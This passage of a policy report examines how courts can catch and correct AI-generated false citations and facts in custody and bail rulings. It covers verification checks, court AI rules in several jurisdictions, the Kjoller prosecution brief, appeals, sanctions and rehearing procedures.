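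## Checks before the ruling

Telling a judge to review AI output carefully helps little, because an invented case looks just like a real one. Readers are more likely to find an error if they have a narrow question to answer and something outside the draft to compare it with. The five questions below cover most of the errors that AI brings into custody and bail cases. The times given are rough estimates.

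| Question | Who can answer it | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Anyone with a legal database | A minute or two per citation | Real cases cited for the wrong point |
| Does the cited passage support the claim? | A lawyer, law clerk or judge | Ten minutes or more per case | Later changes in the law |
| Is it current and binding here? | Someone who knows the local courts and has a service that tracks later rulings | A few minutes, plus the subscription | Differences between the two cases' facts |
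| Does the record support the fact? | The witness, the other side, or anyone with the notes or recording | Minutes for a document, hours for a long recording | Events that nobody recorded |
| Are the score's inputs right? | Court staff, or a defence lawyer with the defendant | A few minutes | Whether the score fits this person |

It makes sense to check first whether a cited case exists, because a quick search can make a slow reading unnecessary. But the search can't show whether a real case supports the claim it is cited for. Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message* describes a brief in *Kjoller v. Superior Court of Nevada County* in which a California prosecutor cited eight cases. Three did not exist, and three others contained nothing like what she claimed. A clerk who only looked up the citations would have removed three and kept five, three of them wrong. Finding one invented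 case is therefore a good reason to read all the others.

For a brief with 15 citations, looking up every citation takes half an hour at two minutes each, and reading every cited authority takes almost four hours at 15 minutes each. A busy family court does not have time to do all that reading for every motion. It could look up every citation and read only the authorities on which the ruling depends. If there are three of those, the reading takes 45 minutes.

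### One custody order, five checks

Suppose Daniel, the 22-year-old whose pretrial score counted someone else's shoplifting charge, has a two-year-old daughter. After his arrest for the bar fight, the girl's mother asks for temporary sole custody. Her lawyer submits a proposed order, written with a chatbot's help, that gives five reasons for granting custody.

| Reason in the draft | What a reader finds |
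|---|---|
| *Marriage of Pellworth* requires courts to favour the calmer home. | No such case exists. |
| *Santosky v. Kramer* requires a father to prove by clear and convincing evidence that overnight visits are safe. | The case is real, but it concerns what a state must prove to end parental rights permanently. |
| Under a 1994 appeal decision, the court cannot review a temporary order for six months. | The decision once supported this, but the legislature has since changed the rule. |
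| The father missed six of his last ten visits. | The contact centre's log shows that he missed two and the centre cancelled four. |
| His new-arrest score of 5 shows that he is a danger to the child. | Without the other man's charge, his score is 3, and it estimates new arrests rather than danger to a child. |

A law clerk could answer the first three questions alone. The fourth requires the centre's log, and the fifth requires Daniel's criminal record. If Daniel has no lawyer, the judge may have to ask him whether the visits and the charge are recorded correctly.

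The checks rule out all five reasons, but they do not decide the case. The mother may still deserve the order, because Daniel does face a charge for the fight and she may have worries about him that the chatbot never mentioned.

The five checks also test only what the draft contains. If Daniel has looked after his daughter three days a week since she was born and the draft omits this, none of the checks would reveal it. The judge has to ask each parent what the draft leaves out.

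### Three readers and one check

A proposed order usually passes several readers before it takes effect. Suppose the lawyer who drafts it misses 50% of the errors, the other side's lawyer misses 40% and the judge misses 50%. If each reads independently, the share that gets past all three is:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10%

If each reader assumes that another has checked the citations, and all three skip the same parts, their misses overlap and up to 40% of the errors get through. The share cannot be higher at these rates, because the other side's lawyer still catches 60%. But people who rely on each other may also read less carefully. If each missed 80% of the errors, about 51% would get through even with independent misses (0.8³).

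In *Torres Campos*, lawyers on both sides and a commissioner failed to catch two fake cases. Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026) reports that the appeal court warned that judges must verify authorities before they sign. That duty matters most when the other parent has no lawyer. If the parent catches nothing, the share of errors that get through rises to 25% if the readers' misses are independent and up to 50% if they overlap.

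A court can do better by giving the readers different jobs. At the miss rates above, three readers who never missed the same errors could in principle catch everything. The drafting lawyer could attach the relevant page of each authority and note where in the record each fact appears. The other parent, who was there for many of the events, could check the facts while a clerk checks the law. The clerk should still look up the important cases in a database, because a lawyer who trusted a chatbot may attach a passage the chatbot made up.

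The judge could instead write the reasons and ask the lawyer to draft only the terms, such as where the child sleeps on which nights. This prevents an invented case in a party's draft from becoming a finding of the court, at least if the judge does not copy the reasons from a brief. But many family judges ask lawyers for drafts because they lack the time to write the reasons themselves.

### What existing rules require

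Courts and legislatures have tried four kinds of rule for AI. Bans forbid certain uses, disclosure rules require people to tell others they used it, and certification rules require someone to vouch for the result. Verification rules require someone to check the result, and they are the only kind that finds errors directly.

#### Bans

Quebec's courts have adopted one of the clearer partial bans on judges' use of generative AI. According to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*, judges may use it to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but not to assess evidence or credibility, decide the outcome or draft the reasons. The courts adopted the guidelines after a newspaper reported that a Quebec decision cited nonexistent case law.

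The High Court of Kerala, in India, took a similar approach in 2025. Its policy forbids district judges to use AI to reach findings or judgments and requires courts to record each use of an AI tool and how a person verified the output.

The rules in England and Wales are less strict. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports on a position statement by Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI. Under the statement, AI tools must not determine a case's outcome or replace a judge's reasoning, but judges may use them if they review, verify and approve every output. A central steering group will oversee all pilots. In 2023, Birss became the first judge known to have written part of a judgment with ChatGPT. He already knew the answer on that point, so he was well placed to spot a mistake, but Quebec's guidelines would probably still forbid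 this use.

Arizona restricts which AI tools courts may use rather than what they may use them for. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Amending Arizona Code of Judicial Administration § 1-509* (2025) limits court personnel to generative AI tools that are on a central list or that their own court's leaders have approved. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Arizona Code of Judicial Administration AI Governance Code* defines court personnel to include judges. Approval can keep confidential files out of unsafe products, but an approved product may still describe a case incorrectly.

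Arizona's Supreme Court has declined to ban judges from using AI, ABC15 reports. It asked a steering committee to recommend any rules needed to give judges clear standards, and a status report is due by 1 March 2027. Heade, a lawyer in the state, supported a proposed rule on AI in judicial work and wants the committee to require disclosure so that people can study the practice and use AI safely.

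All these bans are hard to enforce because a judge can consult a chatbot in private, and nobody else will know unless the ruling contains an obvious mistake.

#### Disclosure and drafts

California's SB 574 became law on 30 September 2026. It requires lawyers to tell the court when they have used generative AI in any document they submit (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). The law will probably take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws signed this year.

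An earlier version would have put a matching duty on judges, requiring them to disclose whether they, or anyone else who researched or drafted a ruling, had relied on generative AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) shows that legislators agreed to replace this with a review of the state's existing standard for judges, which asks them only to consider disclosure. California will therefore require lawyers to tell judges about their use of a chatbot, but not the reverse. The same analysis mentions that the Los Angeles court is testing an AI clerk for judges.

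Some judges voluntarily disclose how they use AI. Sarah Smith, a trial judge in Madison County, Illinois, published a statement of how she uses it, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift*. She uses AI for research, editing and summaries, but not to establish facts or decide how the law applies to them. She also requires lawyers to tell their opponents if they used AI to summarise client records or generate evidence. Her statement lets a parent ask better questions, but it is general and does not reveal whether AI summarised that parent's file.

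A label that discloses only the use of AI has limited value. If most filings carry one, a judge learns little from it and cannot give each labelled document extra scrutiny. A label can also cause trouble when no error has been found, as in the Quidera ruling. A useful disclosure would name the tool, identify the parts it wrote, and state who checked them and against what sources.

The reader also needs the original material. SB 524, a California law from 2025, requires police to disclose AI use in a report and keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report. A defence lawyer can then compare the two to see what the officer changed, but still needs the notes or recording to see what the software added. The same principle would help with social workers' reports.

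Judges' drafts are harder, because judges must be able to change their minds in private. Arizona's code treats draft opinions and judges' notes as internal content. A log like Kerala's might be a reasonable compromise. It could record that a judge asked an AI tool to summarise a hearing, and who compared the summary with the recording, without exposing the judge's provisional views.

#### Certification and verification

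SB 574 also forbids court filings from containing any citation that a responsible lawyer has not "personally verified". The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) show that earlier versions required the lawyer to have "personally read and verified" it. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel had warned in *California's SB 574* that the earlier wording left no room to delegate and could raise the cost of legal services.

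The final wording is easier to satisfy but more ambiguous. A lawyer might think that finding the case in a database is enough, but that check would not catch a real case that has been misapplied. However, lawyers who use generative AI must also take reasonable steps to verify the accuracy of its output, and that duty should cover what a cited case held.

The citation rule is written for attorneys, so it does little about the many parents without one. By signing a filing, these parents already certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their claims. But few of them can judge whether a custody case from another state applies. Sanctions may also come too late, because a party who wants them must normally give the other side 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing, and a judge may sign a temporary custody order well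 before then.

California has stricter rules on verifying AI output for judges' lower-stakes work than for their decisions in cases. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) requires every court that allows generative AI to have a policy requiring reasonable steps to verify its output. Most of the state's 58 superior courts allow it, according to *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* (Sawicki, 2026). But for judges, the mandatory policy covers only tasks other than deciding cases. When they decide custody or bail, a separate standard says they "should" verify AI material, including material others prepared for them. Because that standard applies to a judge "using generative AI", it is unclear whether it covers one who signs a lawyer's AI-written draft.

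American federal courts have had interim guidance on AI since July 2025. It allows judges and staff to use AI but cautions against delegating decisions in cases to it, and recommends that they independently verify what it produces. Each court can set its own policy.

The EU AI Act mainly regulates the product. It classes as high-risk any AI system intended to help a judge research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. Software for purely administrative jobs, such as anonymising judgments, is not included. Makers of high-risk systems must test them for accuracy, build in logging and allow effective human oversight, and courts that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them. Makers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias. These duties were postponed and now start in December 2027.

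The Act should make specialised tools for judges easier to check. But its judicial category does not cover a chatbot that a parent uses to write a statement, and it fits poorly with a general chatbot that a judge uses without permission. Even a tested product can give a wrong answer in a particular case, so someone still has to compare its answers with the source.

| Rule | Who must act | Disclosure of AI use | Checking of output |
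|---|---|---|---|
| California court rule | Court staff; judges when not deciding cases | Required for public work written entirely by AI | Required |
| California standard | Judges deciding cases | Judges should consider it | Recommended |
| SB 574 | Lawyers | Required for court documents | Required |
| US federal guidance | Federal judges and staff | They should consider it | Recommended |
| England and Wales | Judges | Not generally required | Required |
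| Kerala | District judges and staff | Internal record of each use | Required |
| EU AI Act | Makers of AI for judges; courts that use it | Automatic logs | Human oversight required |

#### Whether the rules work

No published study appears to have measured whether any of these rules reduces errors in rulings. The trial courts in *Torres Campos* and *H. C.* ruled before California's standard for judges took effect in September 2025, so neither case shows that the standard failed.

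An auditor could test a rule's effect by drawing random samples of signed orders from before and after it and looking up every citation, ideally with a comparison court that had not changed its rules. If the rule cut the share of orders containing a false authority from 2% to 1%, the auditor would need about 2,300 orders from each period for a good chance of detecting the change. Checking the facts stated in the orders would take far more work.

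Opponents can point to the burden. The Senate Committee on Appropriations, in *SB 574* (2026), expected that an early version of the bill might lead to extra motions and sanctions proceedings, at an unknown cost to trial courts. Overley (2026) reports in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that concerns about burdens on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI have stalled judiciary efforts, and that officials are close to shelving a prominent project. New York's Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts (2026) has proposed a model rule for AI in court papers, and its annual report includes the results of a nationwide study of such rules.

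The extra work is a fair objection to checking every sentence twice, but a weaker one to looking up each case before citing it, since a competent lawyer should do that anyway.

### The three-minute bail hearing

Bail hearings as short as Dane County's leave almost no time for checks. Spending ten minutes on checks for each of 30 people would take five hours, twice as long as the county's longest session. Most checks therefore have to happen before the hearing, and whoever does them has to decide what to check first.

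The best fact to check is one that is often wrong, easy to verify and likely to change the ruling. In Daniel's case, that is the pending charge, because correcting any other single input would lower his new-arrest score by one level at most. A defence lawyer with only one minute should ask him whether the shoplifting charge is his. Staff could make checking easier by sending both lawyers the score's inputs, and the record each came from, before the session.

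An AI-written police narrative takes longer to check, because comparing it with 40 minutes of body-camera footage may take most of those 40 minutes. A quicker safeguard would be for the officer to write a few lines without AI, listing the facts that justify the arrest, such as the car's speed, what the officer smelled and what the driver said. The court could base its probable-cause finding on those lines and treat the AI-written narrative as background. The officer could still be mistaken or lying, but the court would know that the account was the officer's own.

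If even that is missing, the commissioner may have time to ask for it, because the 48-hour limit on finding probable cause often leaves several hours. The commissioner could move the case to the end of the session while someone calls the officer. An open-ended delay would be much worse, because the accused would spend it in jail.

### When nobody can check in time

A good rule for judges is not to rely on legal authority they cannot check. Every real statute or published decision is available somewhere, so a judge who cannot find one loses little by leaving it out. If the legal point is sound, other authority will probably support it.

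The rule is too strict for factual claims, because courts often have only a parent's word for what happened at home, and they test it by questioning the parent. A judge should give an AI-written statement no extra weight for its detail or confident tone, but should ask the parent about it rather than discard it.

Ignoring an unverified warning can also mean underestimating the danger. Suppose 10% of children in similar cases are in serious danger, and a social worker's AI-written notes contain a warning in 80% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the safe ones. Among 1,000 children, 80 of the 100 in danger and 90 of the 900 who are safe would have a warning, so a child with a warning would have a 47% chance of being in danger (80 ÷ 170). The notes are too unreliable to prove abuse, but a judge who disregarded a warning would treat a 47% risk as a 10% risk.

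Applying the rule to a risk score's prediction itself would exclude too much, because it would also rule out a judge's intuition. A more workable rule would require someone to check the score's inputs and test the tool on local cases before a judge uses the score.

The court still needs a default for cases where the check does not happen. In bail cases, the default should usually be release, since the law already starts from there. Where the allegation involves a particular victim, the judge can also ban contact with that person, which restricts the accused much less than jail does. If the police say that a man has just threatened to kill his partner, holding him for a few hours to reach the officer may be justified. But the judge should name the missing fact and set a time for the case to return, so that he is not kept in jail simply because the check is delayed.

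The same preference for liberty may not protect a child. If the court adjourns until someone verifies a claim, the child stays with whoever has them that day, whether or not that adult is telling the truth. That could be a violent father, or a mother who has used a false allegation to keep a good father away.

A short temporary order is often the least bad option because it limits both kinds of harm. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a father will seriously hurt his daughter within a year if his contact is unrestricted. If wrongly keeping them apart for that year would do as much harm as failing to protect her, the cost formula for bail gives a threshold of 50%, and a year-long ban would not be justified. Now suppose the chance of serious harm over the next three days is 3%, and three days of unnecessary supervision would do only a fiftieth as much harm as failing to protect her. The threshold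 falls to about 2%, so a three-day order for supervised contact would be justified. The numbers are invented, and the comparison assumes the girl is safe with her mother.

The argument works only if the order is short, and a temporary order without an end date may not be. The judge should set an expiry date, say who must obtain the missing record, and preserve supervised contact where it is safe. At the next hearing, the judge should not count the routine that the order created as evidence for keeping the order.

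## Correcting a ruling after the error is found

When someone discovers that a ruling rests on a false authority or fact, a court can remedy the harm to the person affected, for example by ordering their release or a new hearing. It can also correct the legal record so that nobody relies on the error again, and punish whoever caused it. A court can do any of these without the others. In *Torres Campos*, the dog case, the appeal court corrected the record and punished a lawyer but gave the losing side nothing.

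### Kjoller v. Superior Court

Kyle Kjoller faced firearms charges in Nevada County, California. He had spent about four months in jail when his lawyers filed a petition for habeas corpus, which asks a higher court to decide whether a detention is lawful. Most of the dates below come from a calendar attached to his lawyers' later brief, Santina, White and colleagues' *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order* (2026).

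| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kjoller's detention begins. |
| 20 August 2025 | His lawyers file the habeas petition. |
| 4 September | Prosecutors oppose it in a brief that cites three nonexistent cases. |
| 17 September | His lawyers report the errors and ask for sanctions. |
| 19 September | The appeal court refuses sanctions. |
| 29 September | The appeal court issues a notice that leads to a new bail hearing. |
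| 20 October | It refuses a second request for sanctions. |
| 14 January 2026 | The state Supreme Court sends the sanctions question back to the appeal court. |
| 27 February | Prosecutors admit that the brief has "all the markings" of AI errors and ask to withdraw it. |
| August 2026 | The appeal court decides to have a referee investigate. |

Prosecutors filed the false brief months after Kjoller's detention began, to argue that he should stay in jail. The appeal court rejected that argument and agreed that his detention was unlawful under *In re Humphrey* (2021), in which the state Supreme Court limited pretrial detention and barred judges from jailing people solely because they are poor. But the appeal court could have rejected his petition without giving reasons. The California Public Defenders Association points out, in a letter attached to the brief by Santina and colleagues, that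 when a court does this, nobody can tell whether the judges relied on a false case.

Sources disagree on why Kjoller was in jail. Daily Journal's *Prosecutor accused of AI hallucinations in habeas brief* (2025) reported that he could not make bail, while the law firm Horvitz & Levy said his petition challenged the denial of bail. The court documents support the second account. His lawyers' brief refers to an order detaining him, and prosecutors twice cited the state constitution to defend that order. According to Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*, they claimed that the provision authorised his detention, an argument that fits a denial of bail better than bail he could not afford. A finding under *Humphrey* alone does not settle the question, because that decision covers both situations.

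The new hearing gave Kjoller a lawful bail decision but did not entitle him to release. He was convicted at trial of illegally possessing firearms, according to ABA Journal's *1 prosecution brief had AI hallucinations, but other issues were human error*. Correcting the bail brief does not undo that conviction, and there is no sign that the false cases affected the trial.

The prosecutors' explanations changed. Madison Maxwell, who wrote the brief, and her supervisor first told Kjoller's lawyer that the cases were real lower-court decisions. Maxwell later blamed having too many browser tabs open. In August 2026, after leaving the office, she swore that she had used generative AI to edit court documents without knowing that it could insert nonexistent cases, though she could not say which errors it had caused. Los Angeles Times' *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (2026) reports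 that she also accused her supervisor of refusing to let her immediately report the mistakes and apologise. The referee will have to test these claims. CBS News' *Nevada County DA faces scrutiny after prosecutors allegedly used generative AI* reports that the district attorney has promised to work with the referee. There appear to be no findings yet.

### What a person must show on appeal

An appeal court usually reviews a custody or bail ruling for abuse of discretion rather than deciding the case afresh. A judge abuses their discretion if the ruling rests on a legal error or lies outside the range of reasonable choices. Errors of law are easier to challenge than errors of fact, because appeal judges decide for themselves what a statute means but normally accept a finding of fact if substantial evidence supports it. Suppose a judge relies on an AI-written report and the mother's testimony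 to find that a boy fears his father. If the father later proves that the software invented the boy's words, the finding may still stand because of the mother's testimony. The father may also have trouble using a recording he found after the hearing, since appeal courts generally consider only the evidence that the trial court had.

Even a proven error may be harmless, meaning that it probably made no difference to the result. For most errors of state law, California courts ask whether the person had a reasonable probability of a better result without the error, which means a real chance but not necessarily one above 50%. An appeal court could therefore reverse a ruling that it thinks was probably right. In criminal cases, the test is stricter for many violations of the federal constitution, because the prosecution must show beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not matter.

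Under the harmless-error rule, many people prove an error but get no change in the result. The public defenders' letter cites a study of California cases from 1997 to 2009 in which courts found prosecutorial misconduct 707 times but reversed in only about 20% of those cases. Some of the other defendants may have had overwhelming evidence against them. In a custody case, the rule can also protect a child from another upheaval over a mistake that did not affect the decision.

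Torres forfeited his argument because his lawyer had not objected in the trial court. The forfeiture rule encourages lawyers to object while the judge can still fix the mistake easily, and it stops them from saving an objection for appeal in case they lose. It is harsh on a parent without a lawyer who first learns of a false case months later. Appeal courts can excuse a forfeiture, but in *In re S.B.* (2004), a child protection case, the California Supreme Court told them to do so rarely and stressed children's need for stability. A child's interests can count against correcting an old error, especially if the child has settled into the home where the wrong order placed them.

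If the judge has not given reasons in a statement of decision, California appeal courts generally assume that the judge made whatever findings the ruling needed. A father whose order contains no reasons may therefore be unable to show that a false report affected it. A party must usually ask for the statement. If the trial lasts less than a day, the request must come before the judge starts considering the decision, so a parent who waits to read the ruling will be too late to ask.

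| Case | Outcome | What the losing party gained | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shahid* (divorce) | Order vacated | A new hearing on reopening the divorce | The false cases in the order, which the other side appeared to have drafted |
| *H. C.* (protective order) | Ruling reversed, new judge | A new hearing | The mother's lawyer had objected before the ruling |
| *Torres Campos* (dog) | Order affirmed | Nothing | His own lawyer had drafted the order and never objected |
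| *Kjoller* (detention) | Bail reheard | A new bail hearing | His detention was unlawful whatever the false brief said |

The mother in *H. C.* objected in time and asked for a statement of decision, but the reversal came 17 months after the tentative ruling. That was about a seventh of her son's life by then. The appeal could not protect him from any danger he had already faced. If his father was innocent, the family still had to go through another hearing, with older memories and a judge who had not heard the first four days of evidence.

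Appeals can also be decided too late to help people in jail. Gerald Kowalczyk challenged his bail in 2021, but pleaded no contest to a misdemeanour that October and went home. The prosecutors' *Respondent Answer to Petition for Review* records that the appeal court dismissed his challenge as moot, meaning that a ruling could no longer change his situation. The state Supreme Court took up the legal question anyway. On 30 April 2026, it held that judges can't deny bail outside narrow constitutional categories and generally can't set it higher than a person can afford, according to Davis Vanguard's *California Supreme Court Clarifies Limits on Bail, Reaffirms Right to Pretrial Release* (2026). The decision clarified the law for other defendants four and a half years after Kowalczyk's release. Prison Legal News' *California Supreme Court Limits Money Bail for Nonviolent Charges* explains that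 his own petition remained moot.

### Challenging a risk score

A defendant who suspects that a risk score is wrong needs to see the facts staff entered and the formula that produced the score. The leading American case on secret formulas, *State v. Loomis* (2016), concerned sentencing rather than bail. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores and sentenced him to six years in prison.

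Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of a secret formula, that using group statistics denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool should not have considered his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that he could check the inputs, which came from public records and his own answers, and that the scores had not determined his sentence. But it barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required written warnings about the tool's limits. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

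The weakness in the Wisconsin court's reasoning is that an input may be wrong without changing the score. With the published PSA formula, Daniel can show that another man's shoplifting charge raised his new-arrest score from 3 to 5 and added a violence flag, and then argue that the error was not harmless. If the formula were secret, he could prove that the charge wasn't his, but not how much it had changed his score. A judge warned that the formula is secret would know to be cautious, but not how far to discount the score.

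Some states have since gone further. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that a defendant was entitled to see the full risk assessment the judge had used to set his probation conditions, not just a summary. A 2019 Idaho law, which is more directly relevant to bail, opens pretrial tools to public inspection, gives defendants access to the data and calculations behind their own scores, and stops developers from citing trade secrets to withhold this material in court.

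The family of someone killed after a wrongful release may have no claim against the makers of a risk score, even if the score contributed to the death. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the developer of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) under product liability law after her son was killed, allegedly by a man whom a New Jersey court had released days earlier. A federal appeals court rejected her claim, holding that the PSA was not a product under the state's statute.

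### Sanctions

A fine usually goes to the court, though judges can also make a lawyer pay the other side's costs. Kjoller's lawyers sought $23,000 for the time they spent uncovering the errors. Even if they had won, the money would not have compensated Kjoller for his time in jail. Defendants generally can't sue prosecutors for damages over their courtroom work either, because the U.S. Supreme Court gave prosecutors immunity in *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976).

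Courts have not treated all lawyers alike. In *People v. Alvarez* (2025), a California appeal court fined a defence lawyer $1,500 and referred him to the State Bar after he admitted citing a nonexistent case and apologised. The public defenders contrasted this penalty with the appeal court's refusal even to investigate the false brief in *Kjoller*, where prosecutors had denied wrongdoing. The comparison is persuasive, since a prosecutor's false authority can help keep someone in jail. The state Supreme Court has partly addressed the disparity by forcing the appeal court to reconsider.

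The Nevada County office argued that sanctions would deter nobody because it had already fixed the problem. Its history weakens that argument. On 28 August 2025, a trial judge warned the office about false quotations in another case. The office says it immediately warned its prosecutors, but they filed at least four more briefs containing false authority. In November, it told a trial court that it had corrected the errors in two cases, although the amended briefs still contained some of them.

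Sanctions might still deter other lawyers, but the evidence is thin. The Los Angeles Times reports that Charlotin's database contains more than 130 California filings with AI-related falsehoods, and that 19 lawyers and people representing themselves were fined. A federal judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) doubted that fines and embarrassment work, given the number of such cases, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the fines.

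Large fines can also discourage lawyers from admitting errors that nobody else has noticed. Let L be the penalty for a lawyer who confesses, H the penalty for one whom someone else catches, and q the chance of being caught. A lawyer who cares only about money will confess if:

L < q × H

If the penalty for hiding an error is $10,000 and the chance of being caught is 10%, the penalty for confessing has to be below $1,000. Courts can encourage confession by lowering the penalty for it or by checking more filings, which raises the chance of catching a hidden error. If the penalty for confessing is too small, lawyers have little reason to file carefully. A sensible compromise is to reduce the penalty a lot for a lawyer who reports the error before it affects a ruling, and much less for one who confesses after someone has spent weeks in jail.

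Lawyers have a duty to correct false statements even when staying silent would harm them less. *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes *Del Biaggio v. Bansen* (2026), in which a California appeal court cited State Bar guidance that this duty applies whether or not a person directed the AI when it made the error. Supervisors can also be responsible. Santina and colleagues cite a New York decision, *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect* (2026), in which a judge found that a supervising lawyer who did not fully understand AI had failed to oversee a junior's work. If Maxwell's account is true, punishing only her would leave much of what went wrong in Nevada County unaddressed.

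### A faster rehearing

A ruling is best corrected before it has done much harm, and the trial court can usually act sooner than an appeal court. California bail law is a suitable model because it gives people jailed for being unable to pay bail a right to an automatic review within five days of the original bail order. Courts do not always provide this review. In *Bunker v. Superior Court*, a higher court had to step in after a trial court refused a defendant's request for one.

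A similar deadline could run from the day someone reports a false authority or fact behind a detention order. To prevent rehearings over minor errors such as a wrong page number, the person asking for one would have to identify the error and explain how it could have affected the ruling. The judge could then decide the question again without the false material.

In a custody case, a hearing within two weeks could at least settle what protection the child needs while the court considers the rest. If the error is purely legal, the judge who heard the witnesses can apply the correct rule quickly. A new judge is more likely to consider the case without preconceptions, but may need to hear the evidence again. The original judge is therefore usually the better choice for an urgent correction, unless, as in *H. C.*, that judge kept the error after a clear warning.

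The court should keep the rehearing separate from any investigation into who caused the error. In two of the other Nevada County cases, defendants were seeking mental health diversion, which offers treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. The acting public defender, Thomas Angell, said both cases had faced long delays while lawyers litigated the false briefs. A court could decide on diversion using corrected arguments and leave the investigation of the prosecutors for later.

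### Telling the people affected

A person who does not know about an error cannot ask for a rehearing, and the deadline to appeal may pass before they find out. In California, a party normally has 60 days to appeal after receiving formal notice that the court has entered the order, or 180 days from entry if nobody sends that notice. A parent who discovers an error later can ask the trial court to change custody, but after a final order the court usually requires a significant change of circumstances. Learning that a cited case was fake may not qualify, because it is not a change in the child's life.

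As soon as the responsible office or lawyer confirms the error, they should notify the judge, the opposing lawyer and the person affected. The notice should identify the false passage, supply the correct source and list every ruling for which a judge received the passage. A notice that mentions only "citation errors" is too vague for a defendant to know whether to seek release. Angell had received no direct apology on behalf of his clients by March 2026, as far as he knew.

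Withdrawing the filing also matters, because other people may copy from it. Prosecutors did not ask to withdraw the brief in Kjoller's case until 163 days after his lawyers reported the errors. Maxwell told a judge in another case that she had taken a false citation from an earlier brief without checking it. By the end of March 2026, the office had not told the defence or the trial court which brief that was. If her explanation is true, the false citation could still be in a third person's file.

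### Searching the other files

Once an office finds one false authority, it should check its other filings, starting with those by the same author in cases where someone is in jail or a child is away from home. The lawyer who wrote a filing is a poor choice to check it, because they trusted its citations the first time. The Nevada County office says supervisors told prosecutors to check their old filings after the trial judge's warning in August 2025. One false brief had been on file for 15 days by then, but no one raised its errors until defence lawyers did on 30 October. Of the six false briefs identified by March 2026, the defence caught five and a judge caught one.

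The office later reviewed 18 months of its filings and reported only minor citation problems that it did not attribute to AI, according to Government Technology's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors*. Kjoller's lawyers objected that it had not disclosed how many briefs it had read, who had read them or how it had recognised an AI error. They are right that these details matter. If reviewers thoroughly check n randomly chosen briefs and find no false authority, the share of all the office's filings that contain it could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That limit is about 10% after 30 clean briefs and 1% after 300.

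A credible review would have someone outside the office look up every citation in a random sample and read the authorities that mattered to a ruling. It should report every false citation, whether or not AI seems to have caused it, because the person in jail suffers the same harm either way. The defence can't be expected to find these errors alone. According to the public defenders' letter, California's trial courts resolved 98% of their felony and misdemeanour cases before trial in 2023–24, often after quick hearings in which nobody had time to check every source.
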